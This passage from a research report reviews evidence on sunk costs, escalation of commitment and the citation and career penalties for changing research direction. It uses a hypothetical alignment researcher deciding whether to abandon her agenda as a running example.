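Suppose Ines passes those checks. She describes the comparison of saved model copies in terms its users accept and agrees that it suits her problem better, but she still stays with goal recovery. The seven years she has already spent on it may be the reason. Economists advise ignoring those years, because her options differ only in their future costs and benefits.

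People find this advice hard to follow. Story (2022), in *Interrogating the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, imagines a tired person who would have a better evening at home but holds a nonrefundable $400 concert ticket. Many people would go anyway. Ines's case is more complicated, because her seven years still help her work and are evidence about whether goal recovery works.

### Funding a division that one chose oneself

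The management researcher Barry Staw started the study of escalation of commitment with an experiment in 1976. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) describe and repeat the experiment in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*. Participants imagine that they run the finances of a company with falling income, which can put an extra $10 million into either its consumer or its industrial products division. Some choose the division themselves, and others learn that somebody else chose it. Everyone then sees five years of results, in which the chosen division has either recovered or kept losing money, and divides another $20 million between the two.

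Staw found that people gave the most money to a losing division when they had chosen it themselves. This condition closely resembles owning a research agenda, because in both cases the person who made the original choice also judges the disappointing results and decides on the next round of funding.

Staw's finding has not held up well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers had 365 participants, about 50% more than Staw, and found that people gave more to the division that was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. But they left out Staw's step of asking the people who chose a division to justify the choice briefly, because explaining a choice also makes people remember it better. Researchers justify their agendas in grant proposals, papers and talks for years, and justifying them could be part of why researchers judge their own agendas differently than outsiders do.

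*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) had 400 participants and found a weaker pattern than Staw's. When the chosen division had done badly, people who had chosen it gave it $8.41 million on average, and the others gave it $6.99 million. When the division had done well, the averages were $11.49 million and $9.02 million. People favoured their own earlier choice, but at least as much after good results as after bad ones. They gave a failing division less than half of the money, even when they had picked it. The $1.4 million gap after bad results is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, and some of it may be sensible, since people who chose a division presumably had reasons to think well of it.

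Two other attempts gave mixed results. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used methods from experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they were responsible for the investment. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of attempts to repeat Staw's study, lists a 2022 replication with a mixed outcome.

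Together, the replications suggest that ownership gives people a modest preference for what they chose. They don't support the stronger idea that bad results make an owner invest more.

### Theatre tickets and a nearly finished plane

Staw's participants were protecting a decision, whereas Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, studied spending itself. In one experiment with real customers, they randomly charged the first 60 people to buy season tickets at a university theatre either the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. After dropping six people who had bought as couples, they counted the ticket stubs. Over the first five plays, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets each, and the two discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

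This famous result is fragile. Across the whole season, price made no significant difference in attendance. The first-half gap is significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that people who pay more will attend more. A $2 discount also reduced attendance as much as a $7 discount, which is odd if the size of the past payment matters.

The effect was much larger in a questionnaire about an aircraft company. In one version, participants imagined that they were the company's president and had put $10 million into a plane that radar cannot detect. When the project was 90 per cent complete, a rival started selling a faster and cheaper plane of the same kind. Of 48 people, 41 (85 per cent) said they would spend the last 10 per cent of the money to finish the plane. In the other version, the rival's plane was already on sale when an employee suggested using the last $1 million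 of the research budget to build one of the same kind. Only 10 of 60 people (17 per cent) agreed.

But the two versions differ in more than past spending. The president gets a $10 million plane for another $1 million, whereas the employee's $1 million has to pay for a whole plane. Arkes and Blumer partly addressed this by raising the employee's budget to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. The planes were then equal, but the employee's cost ten times as much to complete. No group could get a $10 million plane for $1 million without having paid for the rest, so some of the 41 who chose to finish the plane may have done so because finishing was cheap. Research projects raise the same difficulty. Having already spent nine years on a project is a bad reason to continue, but needing only one more year to finish can be a good one.

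Arkes and Blumer also asked new groups how likely the plane was to succeed financially. People who had already invested put the chance at 41 per cent on average, against 34 per cent for people who had not. The researchers could not tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue or whether people raised it to justify continuing.

Another of their questionnaires resembles Ines's choice between methods. Participants imagined owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new press. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offered to sell them a press for $10,000 that was 50 per cent faster than their own and cost half as much to run. Seventy-seven per cent of those who had bought trucks would take the offer, but only 53 per cent of those who had bought a press would. Buying a second press would make the first look like a waste. A team that has just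 finished building software for one method could turn down a better method for the same reason.

Arkes and Blumer explain their results partly by this wish not to appear wasteful and partly by prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. In this account, each further loss hurts less than the one before it, so someone who has already lost $9 million barely feels the loss of another million. Winning the money back would feel like a large gain, which makes a long shot look attractive.

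Arkes and Blumer's evidence on ownership is mixed. When the questionnaire described the plane as another company's project, 37 of 58 people (64 per cent) still wanted to finish it, compared with 85 per cent of those who imagined being president of the company developing it. In a question about ski trips, 54 per cent of people who imagined having paid for two trips on the same weekend chose the $100 trip over a $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more. When both trips were possible prizes and nobody had paid anything, 51 per cent still chose the $100 trip. Arkes and Blumer read this as a failure to show that it matters whether people spent their own money. People may also have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip, in which case their answers are weak evidence about sunk cost.

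Given the 64 per cent figure, Ines may not solve the problem by handing the decision to a colleague without her history. That colleague may still feel that seven years of someone else's work should not go to waste.

### The average effect and its limits

Two large reviews found that people tend to persist with something they have already invested in. One of them, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), covered more than 160 studies of escalation. It found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time, according to *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*.

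*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 comparisons of people with higher and lower monetary sunk costs. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. If both groups' answers follow a bell curve, the typical person with a higher sunk cost is more inclined to continue than about 69 per cent of people with a lower one.

Roth and colleagues separate decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about putting more into something unfinished. The sunk-cost effect was 0.58 for the first kind and 0.44 for the second, a difference that was not significant. The effect weakened with time since payment for things like tickets, but in unfinished projects it was larger when more time had passed between the first investment and the later decision. A research agenda is an unfinished project, so the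 effect on Ines may be stronger in her seventh year than in her second.

Training in economics did not reliably reduce the sunk cost effect. In Arkes and Blumer's study, a third of economics students who had covered sunk costs that semester still chose the more expensive ski trip, about the same share as psychology students. Roth and colleagues found no significant benefit either. Older participants showed a smaller effect in decisions about things already paid for, but age made no significant difference in decisions about unfinished projects.

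The average may not apply to research. Roth and colleagues found that results varied widely between studies, most of which used hypothetical scenarios. Among the samples of people deciding about unfinished projects, only three consisted of non-students who were familiar with economic decisions. In a computer game that the review describes, players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure, and most correctly ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging. The review also left out investments of time or effort that the original studies had not converted into money.

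Researchers invest mainly thought, and psychologists still disagree on whether mental effort produces a sunk-cost effect at all. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) describe an early finding that people favoured an option that had taken them more mental work, and a series of direct replications that failed to reproduce it. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people earn a lottery ticket by working at a task and then offered to swap it for a clearly better one. Of these people, 23 per cent kept the worse ticket. About a third of this was due to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more because they own it.

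The effect of past investment on later decisions is well supported for money, uncertain for mental work, and moderate in size. It justifies checking a given senior researcher's decision, but not assuming the decision is biased.

### A worked example: the founder and the newcomer

One way to check is to do the calculation an unbiased person would do. Suppose an agenda had a 50 per cent chance of being workable when its founder started. A workable agenda has a 20 per cent chance of producing a result each year, and an unworkable one never produces any. Five years have passed without a result.

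If the agenda is workable, the chance of five empty years is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If it is unworkable, five empty years are certain. The two possibilities started out equally likely, so the chance that the agenda is workable is now 0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 1), or about 25 per cent.

A rival agenda has a 30 per cent chance of being workable. If it is workable, it has the same 20 per cent chance of producing a result each year as the founder's agenda, with an equal payoff. The founder would need one year of retooling to enter the rival agenda, and a newcomer would need one year to enter either. The chance of a result is the chance that the agenda is workable, multiplied by 1 − 0.8ᵗ, where t is the number of years left after any retooling.

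| Choice | Result within 3 years | Within 4 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder stays | 12.0% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| Founder or newcomer takes the rival | 10.8% | 14.6% | 17.7% |
| Newcomer joins the old agenda | 8.9% | 12.0% | 14.6% |

The founder does better to stay with three years to go and to switch with five, while at four years the two choices are equally good. A newcomer should choose the rival agenda in every case. An alignment researcher who thinks the work has to produce results within three years, before much more capable systems arrive, could therefore reasonably stay with an agenda that a colleague with a longer time horizon would leave.

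The calculation leaves out the cost of the five years, so the table would be the same whether they had cost $500,000 or $5 million. The years do affect the decision in other ways, because five failed attempts cut the agenda's chance from 50 to 25 per cent and the founder's skill saves a year of retooling. The founder can therefore stay for three years and send every newcomer to the rival agenda without being biased.

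But the gap between the two answers needs an explanation of that kind. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers cite a study of doctors who continued a treatment that wasn't working but were unwilling to start it on another patient with identical symptoms. Continuing doesn't spare a doctor any retooling, and the treatment's failure so far is, if anything, a reason to expect less from it.

Bias can still enter through the estimates. Arkes and Blumer's investors rated their plane's chances about a fifth higher than people who had not invested did (41 against 34). If the founder inflated the 25 per cent estimate in the same proportion, to about 30 per cent, the chance of a result in five years would seem to be 20.0 per cent, and staying would wrongly look better than switching even if the arithmetic were correct.

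The decision is just as sensitive to retooling time. Over five years, the founder should switch only if retooling takes less than about 1.4 years. Measurements of what researchers lose by changing direction are therefore useful, because a founder who wants to stay can easily believe that retooling would take two years.

The founder could also spend one more year on the old agenda and then switch, rather than leave now or stay for all five years. If the two agendas succeed or fail independently, this gives an 18.9 per cent chance of at least one result, which is higher than either row of the table. If that year brings nothing, switching is then slightly better than staying yet another year (14.6 against 14.5 per cent). Someone who never leaves would also say "one more year" every year, so the founder should decide beforehand which year will be the last.

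### Whether past costs can be a reason

Some economists and philosophers argue that honouring sunk costs can be rational. In 2010 Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon pointed out that past spending can carry information, affect a person's reputation, and leave less time and money for alternatives. The worked example already covers the last point, because a researcher with three years left would benefit less from a year of retooling than one with five.

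Their argument from information is correct for some projects. Suppose an agenda has ten experiments, with a 50 per cent chance that exactly one of them will work. Each starts with a 5 per cent chance of success. After five failures, the chance that any of the ten works has fallen to 33 per cent, but the next experiment's chance has risen to almost 7 per cent because only five are left. This holds only if the list of experiments is fixed in advance. Many research agendas gain a new idea whenever an old one fails, and then the failures only lower the odds.

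*Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence* argues that past spending shows how highly someone once valued a project, perhaps after more thought or with better evidence than the person deciding now has. This argument is useful to somebody who inherits an agenda whose founder left few notes, but it is much weaker for the founder. In the worked example, the founder's starting 50 per cent already includes the early enthusiasm, so treating past spending as further evidence would count that enthusiasm twice.

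Reputation is a real consideration because observers reward persistence. In a doctoral dissertation, Umphres (2020) reports four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults. Observers rated people who escalated their commitment after a prior investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who did not, but the pattern reversed when there was no prior investment. The results held when real money was at stake.

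A researcher's future reputation is a future benefit and can be counted. In the five-year comparison, switching leads by only 1.1 percentage points, so a reputational gain worth just over 1 per cent of a result would justify staying. But the gain goes to the researcher, and a funder or lab director judging which agenda will produce a result should leave it out. They should also be wary of reading much into the reputation, because they learn nothing from a decision to stay if the researcher never abandons anything. Observers who know the field may also differ from Umphres's participants and think better of a researcher who stops for good reasons.

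The philosopher Thomas Kelly offered a different defense of honoring sunk costs in 2004. He argued that people can reasonably want past sacrifices, their own or others', not to have been in vain, and that what happens next can affect whether they were. On this view, Ines wants the seven years to have contributed to something, and she understands that she can't get them back.

Kelly's argument shows that the wish makes sense, but it supports continuing only to the extent that continuing is likely to succeed. If Ines spent three more years on the agenda and it then failed, she would have wasted ten years instead of seven. She could also redeem the seven years in other ways, such as publishing a careful account of why goal recovery failed, so that others don't repeat it, or using her software in the comparison of saved copies. In alignment, the researcher's wish also competes with the interests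 of everyone a working method would protect, and they have no stake in whether one person's early papers mattered.

*The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* (Doody 2020) starts from people's wish to tell a plausible and flattering story about themselves. They want to hide what Doody calls "diachronic misfortune", which means roughly that their choices over time have worked out badly. Caring about this isn't unreasonable, because humans are social and need others to understand and cooperate with them. By going to a concert after all, someone who spent $400 on a ticket avoids looking like they wasted the money.

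Doody's motive, the wish to tell a flattering story about oneself, is much the same as the wish not to appear wasteful that Arkes and Blumer describe. They disagree over whether acting on it is a mistake. In the case of a concert, Doody's argument is good, because protecting the story takes only one dull evening. For a research agenda, it may take several years of a skilled person's work and of their students' work. Hiding a failure also harms other researchers, who need to know which approaches have failed. Researchers can best satisfy Doody's motive by naming in advance a date or result at which they will stop, because stopping then looks disciplined and leaves them nothing to hide.

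Promises are the strongest reason to take the past into account, because a promise creates a present obligation whatever the researcher now thinks of the agenda. But the obligation covers only what the researcher promised. Suppose the founder in the worked example has a student who needs another 18 months to finish a thesis on the old agenda. The founder owes that student competent supervision until the thesis is done. This obligation doesn't require the founder to keep the agenda as their own work, and it is a reason not to recruit anyone else to it. Supervising one day a week would take about 0.3 years of work in total. Even with that added to the year of retooling, switching is still slightly better over five years, at 16.9 against 16.6 per cent. Three such students would rightly tip the balance towards staying.

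Obligations to funders depend on the agreement. A grant for a specific piece of software binds the researcher more tightly than one for progress on a broad problem. In either case the funder can release the researcher, and many would prefer a good new plan to two more years of a bad one. Researchers should therefore ask the funder before citing the grant as a reason to continue.

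## Estimating what a change of direction costs and who makes it

The founder in the worked example had to guess how long retooling would take. Publication records can help check that guess. They show how researchers' papers fare after a change of direction and which researchers make one, but not how long Ines would take to learn a new method.

### Measuring a pivot

In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, a 2025 article in Nature, Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far each paper moves from its author's earlier work. They counted how often the paper cites each journal, did the same for the author's papers from the previous three years, and calculated one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of counts. The resulting pivot score runs from 0, when the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, to 1, when the two sets have no journal in common. When a paper has several authors,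 Hill and colleagues average their scores.

Suppose Ines's recent papers cite journals A, B and C 60, 30 and 10 times. Her new paper cites A and B ten times each and journal D, which is new to her, 30 times. Multiplying the two counts for each shared journal and adding the products gives 60 × 10 + 30 × 10 = 900. The length of each list is the square root of the sum of its squared counts, here 67.8 and 33.2. Dividing 900 by the product of the lengths gives a similarity of 0.40, so her pivot is 0.60.

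Hill and colleagues give three examples of researchers who wrote about the coronavirus in 2020. One had studied bat viruses and a related coronavirus in camels, and scored 0.18. Another had studied immune responses to HIV and influenza vaccines, and scored 0.51. The third had worked on crime statistics and networks, and scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the epidemic.

The size of a pivot depends on how far researchers move from their own earlier work, not on how radical the new work is. Ines makes only a small pivot when she writes another paper on goal recovery, however odd her colleagues find the idea, while someone who leaves an unusual agenda for the most popular method in the field makes a large one.

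### What a large pivot costs

Hill and colleagues count a paper as a hit if it is among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Across 25.8 million papers, 7.4 per cent of those with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. They call this difference the pivot penalty.

Large pivots also did worse on other measures of success. Papers with the smallest pivots received about 30 per cent more citations than the average for their field and year, and papers with the largest received about 55 per cent fewer. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints, which authors post online before formal publication, and found that nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were published within five years, compared with two-thirds of those with the largest. If a third of large pivots generally go unpublished, their true hit rate is closer to 1.5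 per cent than 2.2.

Papers with small pivots were between three and seven times more likely than those with large pivots to pass the highest citation thresholds, and the gap widened as the threshold rose from the top 10 per cent to the top 0.1 per cent. The citation data therefore don't support the idea that large pivots are gambles in which most papers fail and a few do extremely well.

But researchers who make large pivots differ from those who don't, so the gap between 7.4 and 2.2 per cent overstates what a given researcher would lose by moving. For papers published in 2010, the chance of a hit falls by 7.8 percentage points between a pivot of 0 and a pivot of 1 across all researchers, but by 5.3 points within one researcher's own papers. In a second sample, of researchers with several papers in the same field and journal, comparing each researcher's own papers shrinks the fall from 7.5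 points to 4.1, and to 3.1 when those papers also appeared in the same journal. Roughly a third to a half of the apparent penalty therefore comes from who pivots. Even the comparison within one researcher may exaggerate the penalty, because people may put less effort into work outside their main line.

These figures allow a rough check on retooling time. Using the 5.3-point figure, a researcher's chance of a hit falls from about 9.2 to 6.6 per cent, a 29 per cent drop, when the size of the pivot rises from a typical 0.2 to 0.7, a moderate to large move. Suppose the founder's yearly chance of a result on a workable rival agenda were also 29 per cent lower. If that handicap lasted all five remaining years, it would be equivalent to about 1.6 years of retooling, just over the founder's 1.4-year limit, so staying would be better. If it lasted three years, it would be equivalent to about 0.9 years,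 and switching would be better. An estimate of two years would require a handicap of about 37 per cent that lasted all five years. Because a highly cited paper is not the same as a successful agenda, this check only shows which estimates are plausible.

### Whether the penalty grows with experience

According to Hill and colleagues, the penalty for changing direction gets about 1.6 per cent steeper with each year of a researcher's career. After twenty years it would be about a third steeper, which seems to be evidence that senior researchers are badly placed to make such a change.

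Their figures have a simpler explanation. In the same calculation, a researcher five years into a career has a 10.7 per cent chance of a hit without a pivot, and a researcher 25 years in has a 12.8 per cent chance. At the largest possible pivot, both have a 3.7 per cent chance. The veteran's chance falls further because it starts higher. A long record seems to give no advantage at that distance, but it does no harm either.

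The extra steepness also disappears when Hill and colleagues compare each researcher's papers with one another. They looked at people who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years. Between a pivot of 0 and 1, the chance of a hit fell by 5.0 points for those in their first three years, 3.7 points for those with four to nine years, and 3.1 points for those with ten or more. The penalty is smallest for the most experienced group, although the difference is within sampling error. Long commitment to an agenda can't be the only cause of the penalty, because researchers in their first three years face it too.

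Hill and colleagues found nothing that removes the penalty for large pivots. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors had more highly cited papers, but their large pivots still did worse than their small ones, and the same was true with and without a grant. Papers with large pivots acknowledged grants much less often, probably because a grant usually pays for work on the topic the researcher proposed. Ines would therefore have less money as well as less skill while retooling.

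### Researchers whose sources collapsed

Researchers choose when to pivot, and they may do so when their work is already going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for an event that pushes researchers to move. They found 13,455 retracted papers and followed people who had cited one before its retraction but had not written it. They compared these people with matched researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year.

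After the retraction, researchers who had cited the paper at least once made pivots 0.025 larger than their matched peers did, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points relative to those peers. For researchers who had cited it more than once, the pivots were 0.037 larger and the hit rate fell by 0.7 points. These shifts are small, but citing a paper twice is very different from building an agenda on it, so the result is weak evidence of how the founder of an agenda would react if its central claim failed.

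Dividing 0.7 by 0.037 implies that a pivot from 0 to 1 would lead to a loss of about 19 percentage points, several times the 5.3 points in the ordinary comparison. This estimate is valid only if the retraction hurt these researchers solely by making them pivot. But readers may also have lost interest in the whole topic, including the papers of people who stayed.

A smaller test of the same kind suggests that this happens. A large project in 2015 tried to replicate 100 psychology findings, and 64 failed. Hill and colleagues followed 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited one of the failures. Their pivots grew by only 0.014 but their hit rate fell by 1.5 points, which would imply that a full pivot lowers the hit rate by more than 100 percentage points, an impossible amount. The estimate is very imprecise, but it is a reason to treat the retraction result as good evidence that researchers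 change direction when their sources fail, and weaker evidence of how much the change itself lowers their hit rate.

### A reviewer's objections

The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, published a review of an earlier version of the study, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*. In their summary, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Kao and Reinstein (2025) quote the one reviewer's praise for the data and the breadth of the result, and list four concerns: the benefits of pivoting, the timing of rewards, changing journal preferences, and the choice to measure pivots by journal instead of field.

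When Hill and colleagues sorted references into 154 fields instead of some 40,000 journals, pivots looked smaller but the penalty remained. Their results were also similar whether they counted citations over two, five or ten years. This addresses much of the concern about timing, though not for ideas that take decades to attract citations.

Journal preferences are harder to rule out as an explanation. The penalty has grown over time in 88 per cent of fields, and a growing preference for specialists among journals and their readers would produce that trend even if pivots had not become any worse. Comparing papers within the same journal removes some of this effect, and it shrank the penalty by a quarter.

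I think the first objection is the most serious for anyone judging a radical bet. Citations to a pivoting researcher's own paper don't measure how the move benefits everyone else. A physicist who brings a method into biology may write a clumsy, seldom-cited first paper, while the biologists who improve on it get the citations. A funder who cares about the field's progress should count that benefit, but can't estimate it from Hill and colleagues' data.

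The measure also works poorly for computing. Databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so a computer scientist who publishes at the same conference every year can seem to pivot constantly. Ten of 153 fields showed no penalty, and the three largest of these were small branches of computing, though the larger branches showed the usual penalty. The score is therefore a weak guide for alignment researchers who publish mainly at conferences or online.

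### Staying put while deep learning took over

The closest match to alignment is a study of machine learning. In December 2012 a neural network called AlexNet sharply cut the error rate on a standard image-recognition test. Neural networks had been around for decades, but most of the field thought them impractical. Over the ten years after AlexNet, deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, displaced the statistical methods that most machine-learning researchers knew.

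*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, by Honglin Bao, Beichen Lu and Kai Li, follows 5,359 researchers who published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading conferences, between 2003 and 2012. On average they had more than ten years' experience when deep learning arrived. The October 2026 version uses a language model to compare the titles and abstracts of each person's papers in a given year with those of their earlier papers, and scores the similarity from 0 to 1. The average was 0.41. The model compares by meaning, so a researcher who applied deep learning to an old problem counts as having moved.

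Bao, Lu and Li then compared each researcher's work across different years, controlling for collaborators and previous results. Before 2013, staying close to earlier work made no difference to how highly a researcher's papers ranked in citations among papers at the same conference that year. After 2012, each extra 0.1 of similarity to earlier work was associated with a citation rank 1.77 percentile points lower and about 0.28 more papers a year.

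Researchers with a similarity of 0.7 to 0.8 published 1.8 more papers a year than those at 0.3 to 0.4, but ranked about seven percentile points lower. Those whose jobs depended on the number of papers they published had good reason not to change direction, even during a revolution.

The penalty was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 but had reached 2.8 points per 0.1 of similarity by 2022. A researcher who looked at the citation data in 2014 would have found no sign that staying was a mistake.

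Bao, Lu and Li also examined which researchers stayed close to their earlier work. Each extra paper in the previous year went with about 0.03 more similarity between new and old work, so the most productive people moved least, as did those who kept working with the same colleagues. Earlier citation success mattered very little, since ranking 50 percentile points higher went with an increase in similarity of less than 0.01. Academic age (years since first paper) had almost no relation to citation rank, and older researchers published slightly more. They didn't test whether older researchers were slower to adopt deep learning. Their evidence is about people with a productive routine, who may be of any age.

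Part of the link between output and staying on similar topics could come from how similarity was measured. The researchers sampled papers so that the sets they compared were of equal size, and larger sets may look more alike because unusual papers average out. When they used a simpler measure without sampling, a standard increase in similarity was associated with 0.08 more papers a year, compared with 0.25 on a measure with sampling. The citation penalty stayed about the same.

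The result has other weaknesses:

- **Very little explained.** The full model accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in citation rank, and similarity alone for 0.4 per cent. Citations are always hard to predict, so this doesn't refute an average effect, but it makes the study nearly useless for forecasting how one person will do.
- **A matched comparison that found no clear penalty.** The researchers paired 926 people who stayed close to their earlier work with 926 who moved but had looked similar before 2013. Those who stayed ranked about one percentile point lower, and a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.34). They also published 0.84 more papers a year, which was not chance.
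- **Dropouts.** The number of people from the group publishing at the two conferences in a given year fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. If every dropout had no impact at all, the penalty vanishes. Bao, Lu and Li consider that assumption unrealistic, since other researchers kept citing the dropouts' earlier work, and a milder assumption makes the penalty slightly larger.
- **Fashion.** Researchers who work on fading topics get fewer citations whatever they do. This explains about a fifth of the penalty.

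In the tables, 15 per cent of the yearly records with a similarity below 0.25 were in the top tenth for citation rank, compared with one of the 296 records above 0.75. I'd discount most of this difference because the rank for a year is the average over that year's papers, and someone who writes six papers in a year will almost never average in the top tenth. People with high similarity write the most papers, so the comparison is biased against them.

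### When moving costs more than staying

Hill and colleagues found a penalty for moving, while Bao, Lu and Li found one for staying. Their findings on output mostly agree, since machine learning researchers who moved published fewer papers both before and after 2012, and large pivots in science generally were harder to publish. Their findings on impact differ, most likely because of the state of the field. In normal times a researcher's old knowledge keeps its value, and moving throws some of it away. When the field itself moves, that knowledge loses value whether or not the researcher moves.

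Hill and colleagues' own data from the pandemic give some support for this. COVID-19 created sudden demand for work on a new subject. Among papers on other subjects in 2020, larger pivots went with lower impact in 89.5 per cent of fields, compared with 59.5 per cent among COVID-19 papers. Some of that drop is noise, because many fields had few COVID-19 papers, and larger pivots still went with lower impact overall.

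| What changed | Evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Hill and colleagues, papers from 2010 | One researcher's chance of a hit fell by up to 5.3 points as the pivot grew |
| A paper that researchers relied on was wrong | Hill and colleagues, retractions | Researchers moved slightly and had 0.4 to 0.7 points fewer hits |
| An urgent new subject appeared | Hill and colleagues, COVID-19 | Large pivots did worse in about 60 per cent of fields, not 90 |
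| A new method took over the field | Bao, Lu and Li, deep learning | Staying cost 1.77 percentile points per 0.1 of similarity, mostly after 2015 |

The fit isn't perfect. If moving normally carries a penalty, researchers who moved before 2013 should have ranked lower, but in Bao, Lu and Li's data they didn't. The two studies use different measures, and a move within machine learning is short compared with a move from crime statistics to epidemics. My reading of the two together is that the state of the field determines whether a move carries a penalty, but neither tests this.

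It also suffers from hindsight, because deep learning is in the data only because it succeeded. A researcher in 2013 could choose to leave kernel methods, an older family of statistical techniques, but could not know which approach would turn out to be right. People who moved to something that later faded are counted as movers too, but nobody has studied a revolution that failed to happen, and a fair estimate of the return to moving would need such cases.

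The pioneers of neural networks are also evidence in the other direction. They kept working on the approach for decades while most colleagues thought it impractical, and in 2013 the field adopted it. Researchers whose earlier work was somewhat closer to deep learning later published more than those slightly further away, and if anything they changed direction less. The deep-learning revolution hurt people attached to the established methods, but it benefited the small group that had stayed attached to neural networks when they were a radical bet.

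The two decisions in this report therefore need different evidence. Bao, Lu and Li's study is relevant to abandoning an agenda when the field has found something better. It provides very little evidence about attempting a bet that breaks with current methods, because the people who moved were joining an approach that was already winning. Hill and colleagues' penalty is a better guide to that decision, since whoever starts a radical bet leaves familiar work and has no established group to join.

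### Who gave up older theories

The physicist Max Planck held that a new scientific truth is accepted mainly because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. If he is generally right, senior researchers seldom abandon an agenda, and the career data are irrelevant.

Historical tests of Planck's principle give it only partial support. Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) examined the reception of Darwin's theory of evolution. Bao, Lu and Li cite their work in support of a weaker version of the principle, in which resistance depends less on age alone than on the position and influence of the people already in charge. Messeri (1988) found that senior geologists adopted plate tectonics faster than their juniors.

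Bao, Lu and Li suggest that senior geologists had broader experience or faced fewer career risks. Job security is plausibly part of the reason, since a professor with a permanent post can back a theory that fails and keep the job. I suspect the kind of change mattered too. Plate tectonics gave geologists a new explanation for rocks and maps they already knew well. Deep learning replaced the methods many machine-learning researchers were good at, so accepting it meant starting again on the technical side.

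Accepting a theory is also easier than changing one's work. A geologist could believe in plate tectonics and go on mapping the same valley. Ines could agree that models have no stable goal and keep publishing on goal recovery because her software does it well. Studies of who accepted a theory, and when, therefore probably understate how hard it is for senior researchers to change their work.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) took Planck's remark about death more literally in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* and found that outsiders move into a field after one of its star scientists dies. This shows that the star's presence kept other people out, perhaps unintentionally. Newcomers may not want to compete with a dominant figure, or may expect that figure's allies to review their papers. The finding doesn't show that the star would have refused to change.

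This is a different drawback of seniority from the one in Ines's case. A founder who is willing to hear criticism may still discourage a student from proposing a rival agenda, simply by being famous. Bao, Lu and Li argue that a revolution can create the same opening while the stars are alive, by making their expertise less valuable.

Evidence on changes of topic is more favourable to experienced researchers than evidence on changes of theory. Bao, Lu and Li report that Zeng and colleagues (2019) found frequent switching went with lower productivity early in a career and higher productivity later. The move into COVID-19 research fits this pattern. In 82 per cent of fields, the researchers who wrote COVID-19 papers had longer careers on average than those who didn't, and in 83 per cent they had a better citation record. They also worked in teams about 28 per cent larger than usual for their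 fields. The biomedical and Chicago studies found that senior researchers are less likely than juniors to take up new ideas in their ordinary work, but they did not hold back when the reason to move was strong and public.

### Students who change discipline

Students have no agenda of their own, so attachment to one can't explain the penalties they face for changing direction. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed all 171,347 applications for doctoral study at a large American research university from 2013 to 2023. Of these, 38.5 per cent were for a different subject from that of the applicant's last degree.

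Among applicants with similar grades, test scores and backgrounds, the average change of discipline lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15 per cent. A drop of 0.06 in undergraduate grade average, on a four-point scale, had about the same effect. Students who changed discipline and got in were also slower to finish. At any given time, they were graduating at a rate about 11 per cent lower than other students, although the margin of error puts the gap anywhere from almost nothing to about 19 per cent.

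They did not make up for it later. They published about as much as other students and received about as many citations, and they were no more likely to be in the top fifth of their year on either measure. As in Hill and colleagues' data, crossing a boundary did not make a very large success more likely.

The ones among these applicants who got in did no better than their classmates, so the admissions committees' caution may have been about right. If the committees had been unfairly strict, the applicants they admitted should have been unusually strong and done better. One university's students in their first years can't settle the matter, and a student who brings a useful method into a new field may need longer than a doctorate to show its value.

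In the same study, the admissions penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a letter from a recommender who published in the new field. The difference was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance, though it was on two others. So a founder who wants to test a rival agenda would probably do well to start by working with someone who already practises it. Machine-learning teams also adapted this way after 2012, by bringing in new co-authors.

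Students who change fields are at a disadvantage because they lack training in the new field and have no one there who can vouch for them, even though they have not yet invested years in an agenda. Some of the pivot penalty for senior researchers must have the same causes. The penalty is therefore not, by itself, evidence of the entrenchment that Dane describes.

### Larger pivots since language models spread

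Language models might make changing direction easier, since they can explain unfamiliar papers and write code in an unfamiliar style. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedicine. They used Hill and colleagues' formula but sorted references by field instead of by journal, so their scores run lower than Hill's and can't be compared directly with them.

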